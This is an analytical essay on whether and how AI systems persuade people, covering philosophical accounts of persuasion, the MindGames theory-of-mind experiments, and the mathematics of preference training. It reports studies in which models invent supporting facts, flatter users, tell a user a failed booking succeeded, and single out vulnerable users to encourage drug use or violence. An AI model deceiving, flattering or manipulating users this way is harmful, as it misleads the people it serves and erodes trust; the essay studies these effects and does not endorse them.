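According to Fogg, then, whether a computer is persuasive depends on people's intentions, not on the object itself. A man might buy a calorie counter to lose weight, while someone else wins an identical one in a raffle. The second was made as a toy and given without any purpose, but its owner plays with it and begins to eat less. On Fogg's account, only the dieter's device is a persuasive technology, although both have the same effect for the same reason.

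Fogg's practical advice fits poorly with the view that persuading requires an intention. He urged researchers to concentrate on technologies designed to persuade, because in those the strategies for persuading are "embedded in the technology itself". This is sensible, and it implies that something in the object persuades. The designer's intention explains why the device has certain features, but the features are what affect the user. A locksmith's intentions likewise explain the shape of a key but play no further part when someone uses it to open a door.

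### A model told to argue for a policy

The purveyor account works best where someone has a definite conclusion in mind. Suppose a water company instructs a model to argue for higher charges, and a tenant who talks to the model changes her mind. The company knows which opinion it wants to spread and uses the model to give people reasons for it. It has never heard of this tenant, but on Mitchell and Douglas's view it still intends to persuade her, because someone who intends to persuade a group intends to persuade each of its members.

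McKenna adapts their four conditions to such cases. The purveyor must use the technology to supply the reasons, and must intend people to adopt the attitude because of them. But the company may not know the reasons. The model might win the tenant over with an argument about river wildlife that nobody at the company had thought of. McKenna suggests that it may be enough for the purveyor to intend that people respond to *some* reasons that the technology provides. That seems fair, since a minister can persuade voters with a speech she has barely read. If the model invents a statistic about leaks, however, Mitchell and Douglas would not count it as a reason, because for them a reason has to be a fact. The company might then have persuaded the tenant, but not rationally.

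It is less obvious why the company should get all the credit. When a barrister wins over a jury, we say that she persuaded them, even though her client wanted the verdict and paid for it. We credit the water company rather than its model because we assume that the model, unlike the barrister, has no intentions of its own. So the purveyor account doesn't entirely avoid the dispute about machine intentions. If the model did have intentions, it could be the one persuading, as the barrister is when she acts for a client.

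Experiments are a stranger case. Argyle and colleagues (2025) used AI to write messages that argued against participants' existing views, using four strategies. All four changed attitudes compared with the control group, and neither tailoring the message to the reader nor letting the reader interact with the AI worked much better than a single generic message. On the purveyor account, the persuaders were presumably the researchers, who certainly designed the messages to persuade. But their aim was to test theories of persuasion, and they would have learned something even if nobody had changed their mind. If they count as persuaders, a purveyor need not care whether people accept the conclusion, as long as the purveyor has directed the machine to argue for it.

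### A model that flatters

Suppose a man tells a chatbot he is thinking of leaving his job to sell homemade hot sauce, and asks for its honest opinion. It calls the plan bold and inspiring, and he resigns. No one told it to encourage him. It praises plans because its training favoured replies that people liked. *Artificial Influence* (2023) makes the general point that systems may persuade in practice even if nobody explicitly designed them to.

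It is hard to find a purveyor who persuaded this man. The chatbot's maker may want customers to enjoy using it, but the company has no view about hot sauce and would probably prefer him to keep the salary that pays for his subscription. McKenna allows for purveyors who don't know what attitude their technology will produce, but he also says that persuasion is directional, and someone who has no idea which opinion will result can hardly intend to move people towards it. Fogg's categories don't fit either, unless the man was secretly hoping that the chatbot would talk him into it. In that case the intent would be autogenous, like that of someone who uses a calorie counter.

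If the company learns that its chatbot does this and goes on selling it unchanged, it becomes more responsible for the result. But being responsible for an effect is different from intending it. A bartender who serves a fifth pint to a man holding his car keys is to blame if the man crashes, even though the bartender didn't want him to.

The man's change of mind wasn't quite an accident either. The chatbot flatters because similar replies pleased people in the past, so the flattery has something like a function. Similarly, a hoverfly's stripes exist because they keep birds away, though no hoverfly ever intended to look like a wasp. The contrast between persuading someone on purpose and influencing him by accident leaves out such effects, which come from selection rather than anyone's plan.

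A disagreement between McKenna and the philosopher Ari Deller shows how much this matters. *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (McKenna 2026) reports that Deller expects companies to optimise language models for persuasion more than for truth, mainly because persuasiveness is easier to train for. People can tell when an argument has persuaded them, but they often can't tell whether it is correct. Deller doesn't think bad intentions are the main reason. McKenna thinks the greater danger is the quantity of arguments that people with various commitments will easily produce. The purveyor account fits McKenna's danger well, because each of those people has a conclusion to promote, but it fits Deller's badly, because a model could become very good at changing minds without anyone having chosen what people should think.

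### A model with a goal that nobody gave it

Finally, suppose a hospital uses a model to compare suppliers of surgical gloves. No one has told it to prefer any of them, but it steers the purchasing manager towards one. When she objects to the price, it brings up delivery times. When she says that delivery doesn't matter, it mentions a rival's product recalls. All its claims are true, and she eventually agrees for the reasons it has given. With other managers, it changes its arguments to suit each of them but always steers them towards the same supplier.

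This differs from a fixed habit, such as mentioning one brand too often, which would continue whatever the manager said. The same test applies to flattery. If a user made it clear that he enjoyed being contradicted, a model with the goal of pleasing him would start to contradict him, while a model with only a habit of praise would go on praising him. The best way to predict the hospital's model is to assume that it wants the manager to choose that supplier. If this assumption kept working in other situations, Dennett would take that as good evidence that the model does want this. Searle would say that it only behaves *as if* it wanted anything.

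The purveyor account doesn't explain this case, because the hospital wanted a neutral comparison and the developer may never have heard of the supplier. Unless the model has intentions, the strict definition implies that nobody persuaded the manager, even though the model answered her objections one by one until she agreed. Mitchell and Douglas's first three conditions describe what happened to her if A stands for the model. Whether it was persuasion by their account depends entirely on whether a machine can have intentions.

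One could accept that nobody persuaded the manager. That would matter for blame, since we can't reproach a model that intended nothing as we would a salesman who had taken a bribe. It would also matter to anyone who shares Galley's view that persuasion is a way of recognising people as rational agents, because nobody would have recognised her as one.

Even so, the model's output could still be persuasive. Perhaps only a being with intentions can persuade, but the adjective "persuasive" applies more widely. Juries find fingerprints persuasive, though fingerprints have no intentions. If the hospital randomly assigned some managers to use the model and others to work from a plain list of prices, the difference between the groups' choices would be the same whichever philosopher was right about intention. The hospital would have good reason to run that test even if everyone agreed that nobody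 had persuaded the first manager.

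## Whether persuading requires understanding the listener

The imaginary model that steered hospital managers towards one supplier produced a different argument for each manager. A salesman could hardly do that without understanding his customers, and many people assume the same is true of a machine.

In *Hacking humans* (2017), on LessWrong, Stuart_Armstrong worried that an AI might change people as much as brainwashing does while using only methods that we consider safe, such as quiet rational conversation. A user called Han replied that being a computer doesn't give you "charisma powers", and that anyone who expects an AI to be more charismatic than people must also assume that it "understands our social feelings better than we understand them". Han doubted that this would happen, because much of being human doesn't show from the outside, and the AI systems of the time got stuck on superficial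 patterns in human behaviour.

It is doubtful that even people need to understand their listeners to be charismatic. Charismatic people often can't explain why others are drawn to them, and a psychologist who can explain it may not be charismatic. If people's charisma doesn't come from a better understanding of social feelings, a machine may not need a better understanding to be more charismatic than people.

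### Orchids

Many orchids of the genus *Ophrys* lure male bees by imitating females. The flower gives off a scent very like the sex pheromone of a particular bee species. A male lands on it, tries to mate and flies away with pollen stuck to him, which he carries to the next flower he tries to mate with. In some tests, males have preferred an orchid's scent to that of females of their own species.

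An orchid has no nervous system and understands nothing about bees, yet it can attract male bees better than a female bee can. So something can be better than its rival at attracting others without understanding them better. Training might give a machine persuasive words much as natural selection gave the orchid an attractive scent.

But an orchid can't respond to an individual bee. If the bee flies off, the orchid can't try another scent, and its one lure doesn't work on most other insects. A chatbot has to answer newly worded objections from people who want different things. The orchid also attracts the bee without persuading it, because the bee doesn't weigh reasons. Han could therefore accept the example and still say that anything able to win over many kinds of people in conversation must understand them in some sense.

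### Noticing cues and modelling minds

Suppose a market trader has noticed that customers who pick up the same melon twice usually buy it if he takes a little off the price. He lowers the price whenever a customer does this, without wondering what they are thinking. Another trader works out that a customer wants the melon but believes the stall opposite sells melons for less, so she tells him the other stall has sold out. The first trader reliably responds to a cue, while the second explicitly models what the customer believes and wants, and uses that model to choose what to say.

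In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to predict or explain behaviour by the beliefs and desires behind it. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and you are asked where she will look when she comes back. The answer is the basket, because she believes the marble is still there. But Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that you could get this right with the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. You would be like the first trader, and you wouldn't need to attribute a belief to Sally.

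The two traders are easier to tell apart when a customer doesn't reveal what he wants. The second trader realizes she doesn't know, so she asks him. Moore and colleagues built MindGames, a game in which a persuader has to do the same. They call the ability it tests "planning theory of mind", which means using a causal model of someone's mind to plan how to change it.

### A game of selective disclosure

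In the game, a persuader and a listener exchange typed messages about three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things. In a scenario about ocean energy, for example, these are energy production, marine ecosystems and coastal economies. That makes nine effects in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener knows only five. The listener's score for a proposal *p* is

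*V*(*p*) = *v*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) + *v*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>(*p*) + *v*<sub>3</sub>*u*<sub>3</sub>(*p*)

Here *v* is 1 for something the listener likes, −1 for something it dislikes and 0 for something it doesn't care about. The value of *u* is 1 if the proposal raises that thing, −1 if the proposal lowers it, and 0 if the proposal has no effect on it or the listener doesn't know about the effect.

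Suppose the persuader wants A. The researchers chose the effects and values so that:

- the listener initially prefers another proposal, say C;
- it switches to A if it learns two particular facts;
- it prefers B if it learns all four of the missing facts.

The persuader therefore fails by disclosing nothing and also fails by disclosing everything.

In the first experiment, the listener was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score, and eloquence had no effect on it. It answered questions about its information and preferences but volunteered neither. The persuader could see both on the screen in the *revealed* condition, but had to ask about them in the *hidden* condition.

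In a hidden round about education policy, one participant wanted the bot to choose A and began by asking which option it preferred. It preferred C, with A and B tied behind. When asked what it liked and disliked, the bot said it disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. The participant then mistakenly recommended A because it would raise student achievement, and the ranking didn't change. The next message pointed out that A would lower economic competitiveness and C would raise it. Because the bot disliked competitiveness, the first fact raised A's score from 0 to 1 and the second lowered C's from 1 to 0, if we set B's score at 0. The bot switched to A, and the participant won without disclosing anything more.

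Winning by luck is difficult. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two spoil the result and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

*P* = (7/9)<sup>*n*</sup> × [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>*n*</sup> + (5/7)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result is highest, at about 7.5%, when *n* is 6.

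The researchers tested o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It won 65% of revealed games but only 6% of hidden ones, no better than chance. The human results came from an earlier study by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), in which 124 people played about 400 games and won 22% of revealed games and 29% of hidden ones. That study also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which, like o3, won most revealed games (78%) but did not do significantly better than chance in hidden ones.

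A hidden round about AI policy shows how o3 could go wrong. It argued three times that A would speed up development and raise public trust before asking whether the bot valued either. The bot disliked both. o3 then argued that faster progress would shorten a "wild-west phase", but the bot only adds up effects, so this argument had no bearing on its choice. o3 also claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, and calculated from this that A was the best choice. The game doesn't assign sizes to effects, and the bot didn't change its choice.

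In a hidden game, o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions, while people disclosed 2.5 and asked 6.1. Moore and colleagues conclude that people were modelling the bot's mind and filling gaps in that model, whereas o3 relied on associations between situations and persuasive moves.

That fits the hidden games, but people's results in the revealed games are puzzling. If people were good at using a model of the listener, having everything they needed on the screen should have helped them, but it didn't. Moore and colleagues suggest that the game requires finding out what the listener knows and wants, then working out which facts will change its choice. People may be better at the first skill and o3 at the second. The human participants also varied a great deal, from some who never won to others who won every game they played.

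Moore and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations for o3's failure. It may have lost track of a plan that took many steps. It may also have been badly prepared for a partner that never volunteers anything, since it learned from the writing of people who usually do. The bot also relied on another model, GPT-4o, to recognise disclosures and questions, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 in which a human rater found a disclosure. But people faced the same errors, so these explain the gap only if o3's denser messages were harder to classify.

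### When the listeners are people

In the second experiment, human listeners replaced the bot. Each received a set of values and some of the facts, and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, listeners used their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey, so a persuader could now also win by changing what the listener cared about. The table shows how often persuaders got the choice they wanted.

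| Listener | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person in an assigned role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, the model almost never persuaded the bot, but it persuaded about half of the human listeners. This is the main evidence that persuasion doesn't require planning theory of mind.

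The samples are small, however. The researchers excluded every game in which the listener, before the conversation, made a choice that didn't fit their own values, which left 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. The 94% figure is 17 wins in 18 games. In the hidden games, o3's lead over human persuaders wasn't significant in either experiment. It became significant in the third when the researchers put the excluded games back, so the exclusions may have obscured a real advantage. In the revealed games, o3's lead was significant in both experiments, although in the third it narrowly missed the usual threshold after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

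People were much easier to persuade than the bot, partly because they volunteered information. In the hidden role-play games, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game, perhaps because listeners told it what they wanted anyway. Also, when two proposals scored the same, the bot kept its first choice, whereas a person could switch to the one the persuader wanted and lose nothing. By their assigned values, the role-playing listeners' choices were never worse than the bot's would have been on the same information, and in 19% of games they were better.

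The researchers also calculated how often the bot would have given in if it had received the same information as the human listeners. In o3's hidden role-play games, it would have given in 2% of the time, so o3 was not usually winning by finding the two decisive facts. But the figure for human persuaders was also 2%, and some people had clearly been able to model the bot when they had to. The calculation therefore shows that these listeners could be persuaded in other ways, but it can't show that a persuader was unable to model them.

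In some conversations, o3 seems to have relied on invention. The game gave persuaders only some background and the effects of each proposal. Yet in a round about school lunches, o3 told a listener that, according to studies, children who have too many options waste more food. The listener, who had preferred the menu with more choice, began to change their mind and eventually agreed with o3. Another listener heard much the same case about the same menus and held out, objecting among other things that chicken nuggets are bad for children. A persuader who makes up facts needs the listener's trust more than a model of the listener's beliefs. (o3 also supplied more information than people did, which may account for some of its success.)

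Still, o3 responded to what its listeners told it. When one said that the health of the oceans mattered most, it replied "Then B is your ally" and described reefs growing around B's turbines. When another worried about protein, it brought up beans and lentils. These replies show at least the first trader's sensitivity to cues, which an orchid doesn't have. It is hard to tell whether o3 also had a model of what the listener believed, because either kind of understanding could have produced these replies.

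### Newer models

Several generations of models have appeared since o3, and there seem to be no published MindGames results for any of them. Two studies from 2026 test related abilities.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether six models could give characters in a story certain beliefs by moving people and objects, without talking to the characters. For example, a model could make a hotel guest wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard by bringing her into the room while the clock is there, sending her out and then moving it. Some tasks required giving one character a belief about another's beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks. It was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more than theirs with the story's setting, such as a hospital or a wedding. Both people and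 models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

This is strong evidence that a model can plan around beliefs. But the characters only watched what the model arranged for them to see, so the model could work out their beliefs without asking. In that respect the tasks resemble the revealed games, in which even o3 beat people. Moving a clock behind someone's back also isn't persuasion, because nobody communicates anything to them.

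In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model a profession each and had them try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. If one is a baker and the other a carpenter, the list might be "oven", "saw", "table" and "music". If each knows the other's profession, "table" is the sensible choice because it relates to both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this, the baker should choose "saw". If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and choose "music".

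Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other models, which were smaller, did so only 20% to 30% of the time in the second. In the third, even Gemini struggled unless it was instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most failures there occurred because players chose words that suited their own profession, as if the other player knew what it was. There were only ten scenarios, and Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote them. Even so, its success in the second situation suggests that a newer model can keep its own knowledge apart from someone else's, which is part of what the hidden game requires. Neither study tests whether a model will find out what a stranger wants before trying to persuade him, so o3's 6% is weak evidence of what current models would do.

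### A program with a theory of its audience

Machines other than language models have also persuaded people. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (Clark and Bringsjord, 2024) describes the "lying machine", a 2010 program that contains an explicit account of how people reason badly. It stores its own beliefs separately from those it attributes to its audience. It predicts what the audience will conclude using the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory that people reason by imagining the situations in which a statement would be true, and often leave some of them incomplete. The program then looks for the easiest chain of reasoning from what the audience already believes to the conclusion it has to promote, using steps that need only seem valid.

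One of the errors it exploits appears in a puzzle about a hand of cards. Suppose exactly one of these statements is true:

1. If there is a king in the hand, there is an ace.
2. If there isn't a king in the hand, there is an ace.

Is there an ace? Nearly everyone answers yes. But one of the statements has to be false, and in standard logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Both have the same second part, so there is no ace. (Many philosophers deny that the ordinary word "if" works this way. On other readings, we can't tell whether there is an ace, but the popular answer still doesn't follow.)

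In one experiment, some people solved reasoning problems alone, while others judged arguments for possible answers. The theory predicted errors on half of the problems. People working alone were 22 percentage points less accurate on these than on the others. The gap was 68 points for people who read the lying machine's arguments, and 32 points for a group who read arguments that fitted neither logic nor the theory. In a second experiment, people saw the machine's fallacies beside valid arguments for the opposite answer and still tended to prefer the fallacies. They remained confident throughout.

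Clark and Bringsjord call the lying machine a genuine sophist because it represents beliefs and intentions and reasons with them. They consider language models mere instruments of sophistry because a neural network processes only numbers, which they say have no content that anyone could believe. But a computer also stores the lying machine's formulas as numbers. Those numbers represent the audience's beliefs if they function as a record of them, and some of the numbers in a language model could function that way too.

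The lying machine has an explicit model of its audience, but it can't detect cues from the person reading its argument, such as a frown at the second premise. With human listeners, o3 was nearly the reverse. It readily used whatever they told it but showed little sign of working out what they didn't know. Both persuaded people, so neither kind of understanding seems to be necessary for persuasion in general. But with a listener as unhelpful as the bot, a persuader will rarely succeed without finding out what that listener knows and wants. Moore and colleagues suspect that people who think hard about arguments are also harder to win over with stock rhetoric, and that human persuaders may therefore do better with them than o3 would, but they haven't tested this.

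Han's claim was about charisma, which none of these experiments measured. Nobody asked the listeners whether o3 seemed exceptional or whether they would follow its advice on anything else. The people it competed against were ordinary online participants who earned a dollar for each success, and beating them doesn't show that o3 has more charisma than the most charismatic people.

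## How training on human approval produces persuasive output

o3 won over many human listeners without working out what they didn't know, so its success presumably had some other source. According to the counterclaim, that source is training. If people reward a system for replies they like, it will produce more replies of that kind, whatever it grasps. The mathematics of this training is fairly simple, so we can check what the argument assumes.

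### From comparisons to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the mathematics behind reward models. A language model already trained on examples of good answers writes pairs of replies, people choose the one they prefer from each pair, and the reward model learns from those choices.

The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new last layer, which turns a prompt and a reply into a single number, the score *r*. To connect scores with choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers reply *a* to reply *b*:

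*P*(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*<sub>a</sub>) / [exp(*r*<sub>a</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>b</sub>)]

Here exp(*x*) is *e*<sup>*x*</sup>, and *e* is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A reply 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one 2 points ahead wins 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If raters choose the warmer of two otherwise similar replies 88% of the time, the warmer replies will score about 2 points higher. Nobody has to define warmth for the reward model or explain why the raters liked it.

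### From scores to replies

If developers simply trained the language model to score as high as possible, it might end up giving everyone the same few replies. It might also drift into strange text that scores well only because the reward model has never seen anything like it. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The language model's training then aims to maximise

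average score − *β* × drift

The drift is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the new model gives. The number *β* (beta) sets the price of drifting, so a large *β* keeps the model close to where it started. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(*r* / *β*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". After doing the multiplication for every possible reply, we divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

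In a simplified example, the model has only two possible replies to the man who wanted to leave his job to sell hot sauce. A flattering reply that calls the plan inspired has a probability of 10%, and a plain one that points out he has no customers has a probability of 90%. The reward model gives the flattering reply 2 points and the plain one 0, and *β* is 0.5.

- Flattering: 0.1 × exp(2 / 0.5) = 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46
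- Plain: 0.9 × exp(0 / 0.5) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The new probability of flattery is 5.46 / (5.46 + 0.9), or about 86%. The penalty keeps it from reaching 100%. Flattering the man every time would raise the average score from 1.72 to 2, but it would raise the penalty by more, from 0.79 to 1.15.

With a *β* of 2, the flattering reply would rise only to 23%. The result also depends on how likely the reply was before training. With the original *β*, a reply that began at one in a thousand would rise to about 5%, and one that began at zero would stay at zero. In this idealised form, training can only change the probabilities of replies that the model could already have given. This is a weak restriction on a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including love letters and sales talk.

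Real training only approximates this solution, through many small adjustments. Other methods can get a similar result. Rafailov and colleagues' own method adjusts the language model directly to fit the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write several replies and send the user only the highest-scoring one. If one reply in ten is flattering, and flattering replies always score highest, a user who gets the best of 12 replies has a 72% chance of being flattered.

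These calculations do not include charm, an intention to please, or any understanding of the listener. But if raters prefer charming replies, training makes such replies more common, as the counterclaim requires.

The finished model may still understand something. The formula gives the probability of each reply but doesn't describe how the network produces it. Pleasing thousands of very different people might require something that deserves to be called understanding, and the training would then favour that too.

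### What the raters have to prefer

The 2-point advantage for flattery is hypothetical. If the plain reply had scored higher, the same training would have made flattery rarer. So the counterclaim also needs evidence about which replies real raters prefer and which ones reward models score higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines one kind of flattery, agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper proves that a small amount of training makes agreement more common if agreeing replies score higher, on average, than replies that correct the user. These scores depend on raters' choices between agreeing and correcting replies.

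Training may not increase agreement even if agreeing replies win most of these comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply by 60% to 40% in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99% to 1% in the tenth. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing reply scores about 0.4 points higher in each of the nine pairs and 4.6 points lower in the tenth. Agreeing replies therefore have a slightly lower average score, and light training would make agreement a little less common.

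Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and choosing from more replies increased it further. On the other questions, the same procedure made sycophancy less common.

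So these reward models favoured the truth more often than not. *Artificial Influence* reports that GPT-4's score on a truthfulness test rose to about 59% after training on human feedback. Training on approval can favour accuracy when raters recognise and value it. The counterclaim is right about sycophancy only where raters, or the reward models that imitate them, favour agreement.

Raters might prefer sycophantic answers because they seem kinder, or because the raters share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to be worse when users rate the answers to their own questions. They haven't tested this, but chatbot users do this whenever they press a thumbs-up button.

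### Approval from users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But it did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025.

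The new version flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By that Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

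This is the company's own early assessment, and the update changed several things at once. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably made the problem worse. The episode fits the counterclaim, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for a model that flatters users. It also suggests that approval of single replies is a poor measure of charm, because a compliment that earns a thumbs-up may become tiresome within days.

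*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative test from Meta. Users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, can add a heart to a reply, and do so about once in a thousand replies. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction no weight, a little weight or more weight, and randomly assigned real users to the three versions.

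The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version trained with no weight on them, or about 128 instead of 100 per 100,000 replies. Its tone was more positive and "bubbly", and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its helpfulness score from another reward model fell by 16%. Although hearts are a crude measure of charm, this is good evidence that training on approval can make a chatbot more appealing to real users.

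The training also made the model say goodbye more often. People often add a heart when a conversation is ending, so replies containing "bye" had received twice as many hearts as average. The share of such replies rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was typing gibberish. A person who understood charm wouldn't do that. But the goodbyes can't explain much of the result, because even if saying "bye" itself doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would have increased the total number of hearts by only about 2%.

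An older paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), shows that the same kind of training can also produce tailored behaviour. The researchers trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings to a chatbot that mentioned the error, and after training the chatbot told them that the booking had gone through. The researchers then filtered out of the training data any conversations that another model judged harmful. The lies stopped, but the chatbot began to discourage people from booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

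In another scenario, users described a problem to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and some of them gave it good ratings if it encouraged their drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This is harder with paid raters because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply and can only suit raters in general. Users who rate their own conversations have often told the chatbot a good deal about themselves.

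Because the users were simulated, this experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. But it does show that a model trained only on listeners' ratings can learn to respond to differences between them. Such a model is at least as sensitive to its listeners as the market trader who lowered his price whenever a customer picked up the same melon twice.

### Flattery that changes minds

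Pleasing someone is different from persuading them, but a sycophantic chatbot can do both. When it agrees with a user who is fairly sure of something, it can make her very sure. Becoming more certain is also a change of mind, and she may act differently as a result.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how often 11 language models sided with people who asked about their own behaviour. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the writer in every one of these posts, but on average the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

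In a later experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made one version of the chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models and another version non-sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Because the experiment compared two chatbots, part of these differences could come from the non-sycophantic version making people doubt themselves.

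People also rated the sycophantic version's replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would favour the version that made people less likely to apologise, even if no one intended that result. Training for approval can therefore indirectly produce persuasion as well as charm.

However, a sycophantic model does not persuade everyone in the same direction. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favour agreement on both sides of the same issue. Suppose a chatbot talks to 100 supporters of higher water charges, who become 5 points more favourable, and to 100 opponents, who become 5 points less favourable. The average change in support is zero, although the chatbot has changed the views of all 200 people. A study that measured only the average would find no persuasive effect.

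### Training for persuasion itself

Developers can measure how much a conversation changes what people think, instead of asking them which reply they like. The results may be quite different, since a speaker can be persuasive without being charming.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried this in experiments with 76,977 British adults, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

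The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

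As an alternative, the researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this had no significant effect on persuasion. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later training OpenAI gave them.

| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, with and without the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
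| Open models, with and without imitation training | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

OpenAI's own training thus made a bigger difference than the researchers' attempt to increase persuasion. The counterclaim would be stronger if approval ratings were the cause, but Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. The extra reward for thumbs-up ratings can't explain the difference, because it came only with the withdrawn update a month later.

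The more persuasive methods worked mainly by adding more factual claims to the conversation. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values, and the reward model also favoured replies with more claims. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

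The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The reward model scored replies only for their effect on opinions, so the procedure did not discourage false claims in persuasive replies.

Training Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions made it cheerful and less helpful, whereas training models to change opinions made them pack their responses with claims. If approval and persuasion were the same target, we would expect more similar results. Training can evidently make a machine more persuasive without making it more charming, and people might well find it tiring to talk to a partner who makes 25 factual claims in one conversation.

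### Predicting people and influencing them

Sceptics object that none of this is practice at dealing with people. A language model learns from text and ratings, which may teach it to predict what people believe or prefer, but predicting people is different from influencing them. Someone who had read every book about poker but never played could tell you what good players do, and would probably still lose money. Sceptics argue that a model would need to practise on large numbers of real people, which is expensive, or on other AI systems, which may not react as people do. They therefore expect AI's social skills to stay poor even as it improves at other things.

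The objection identifies a real problem, as the goodbyes at Meta illustrate. The reward model had learned that hearts and farewells go together, but that correlation doesn't establish whether farewells make people fond of the chatbot or people who are already fond of it add a heart when they leave. The model could therefore predict hearts accurately and still be a poor guide to how the chatbot should respond.

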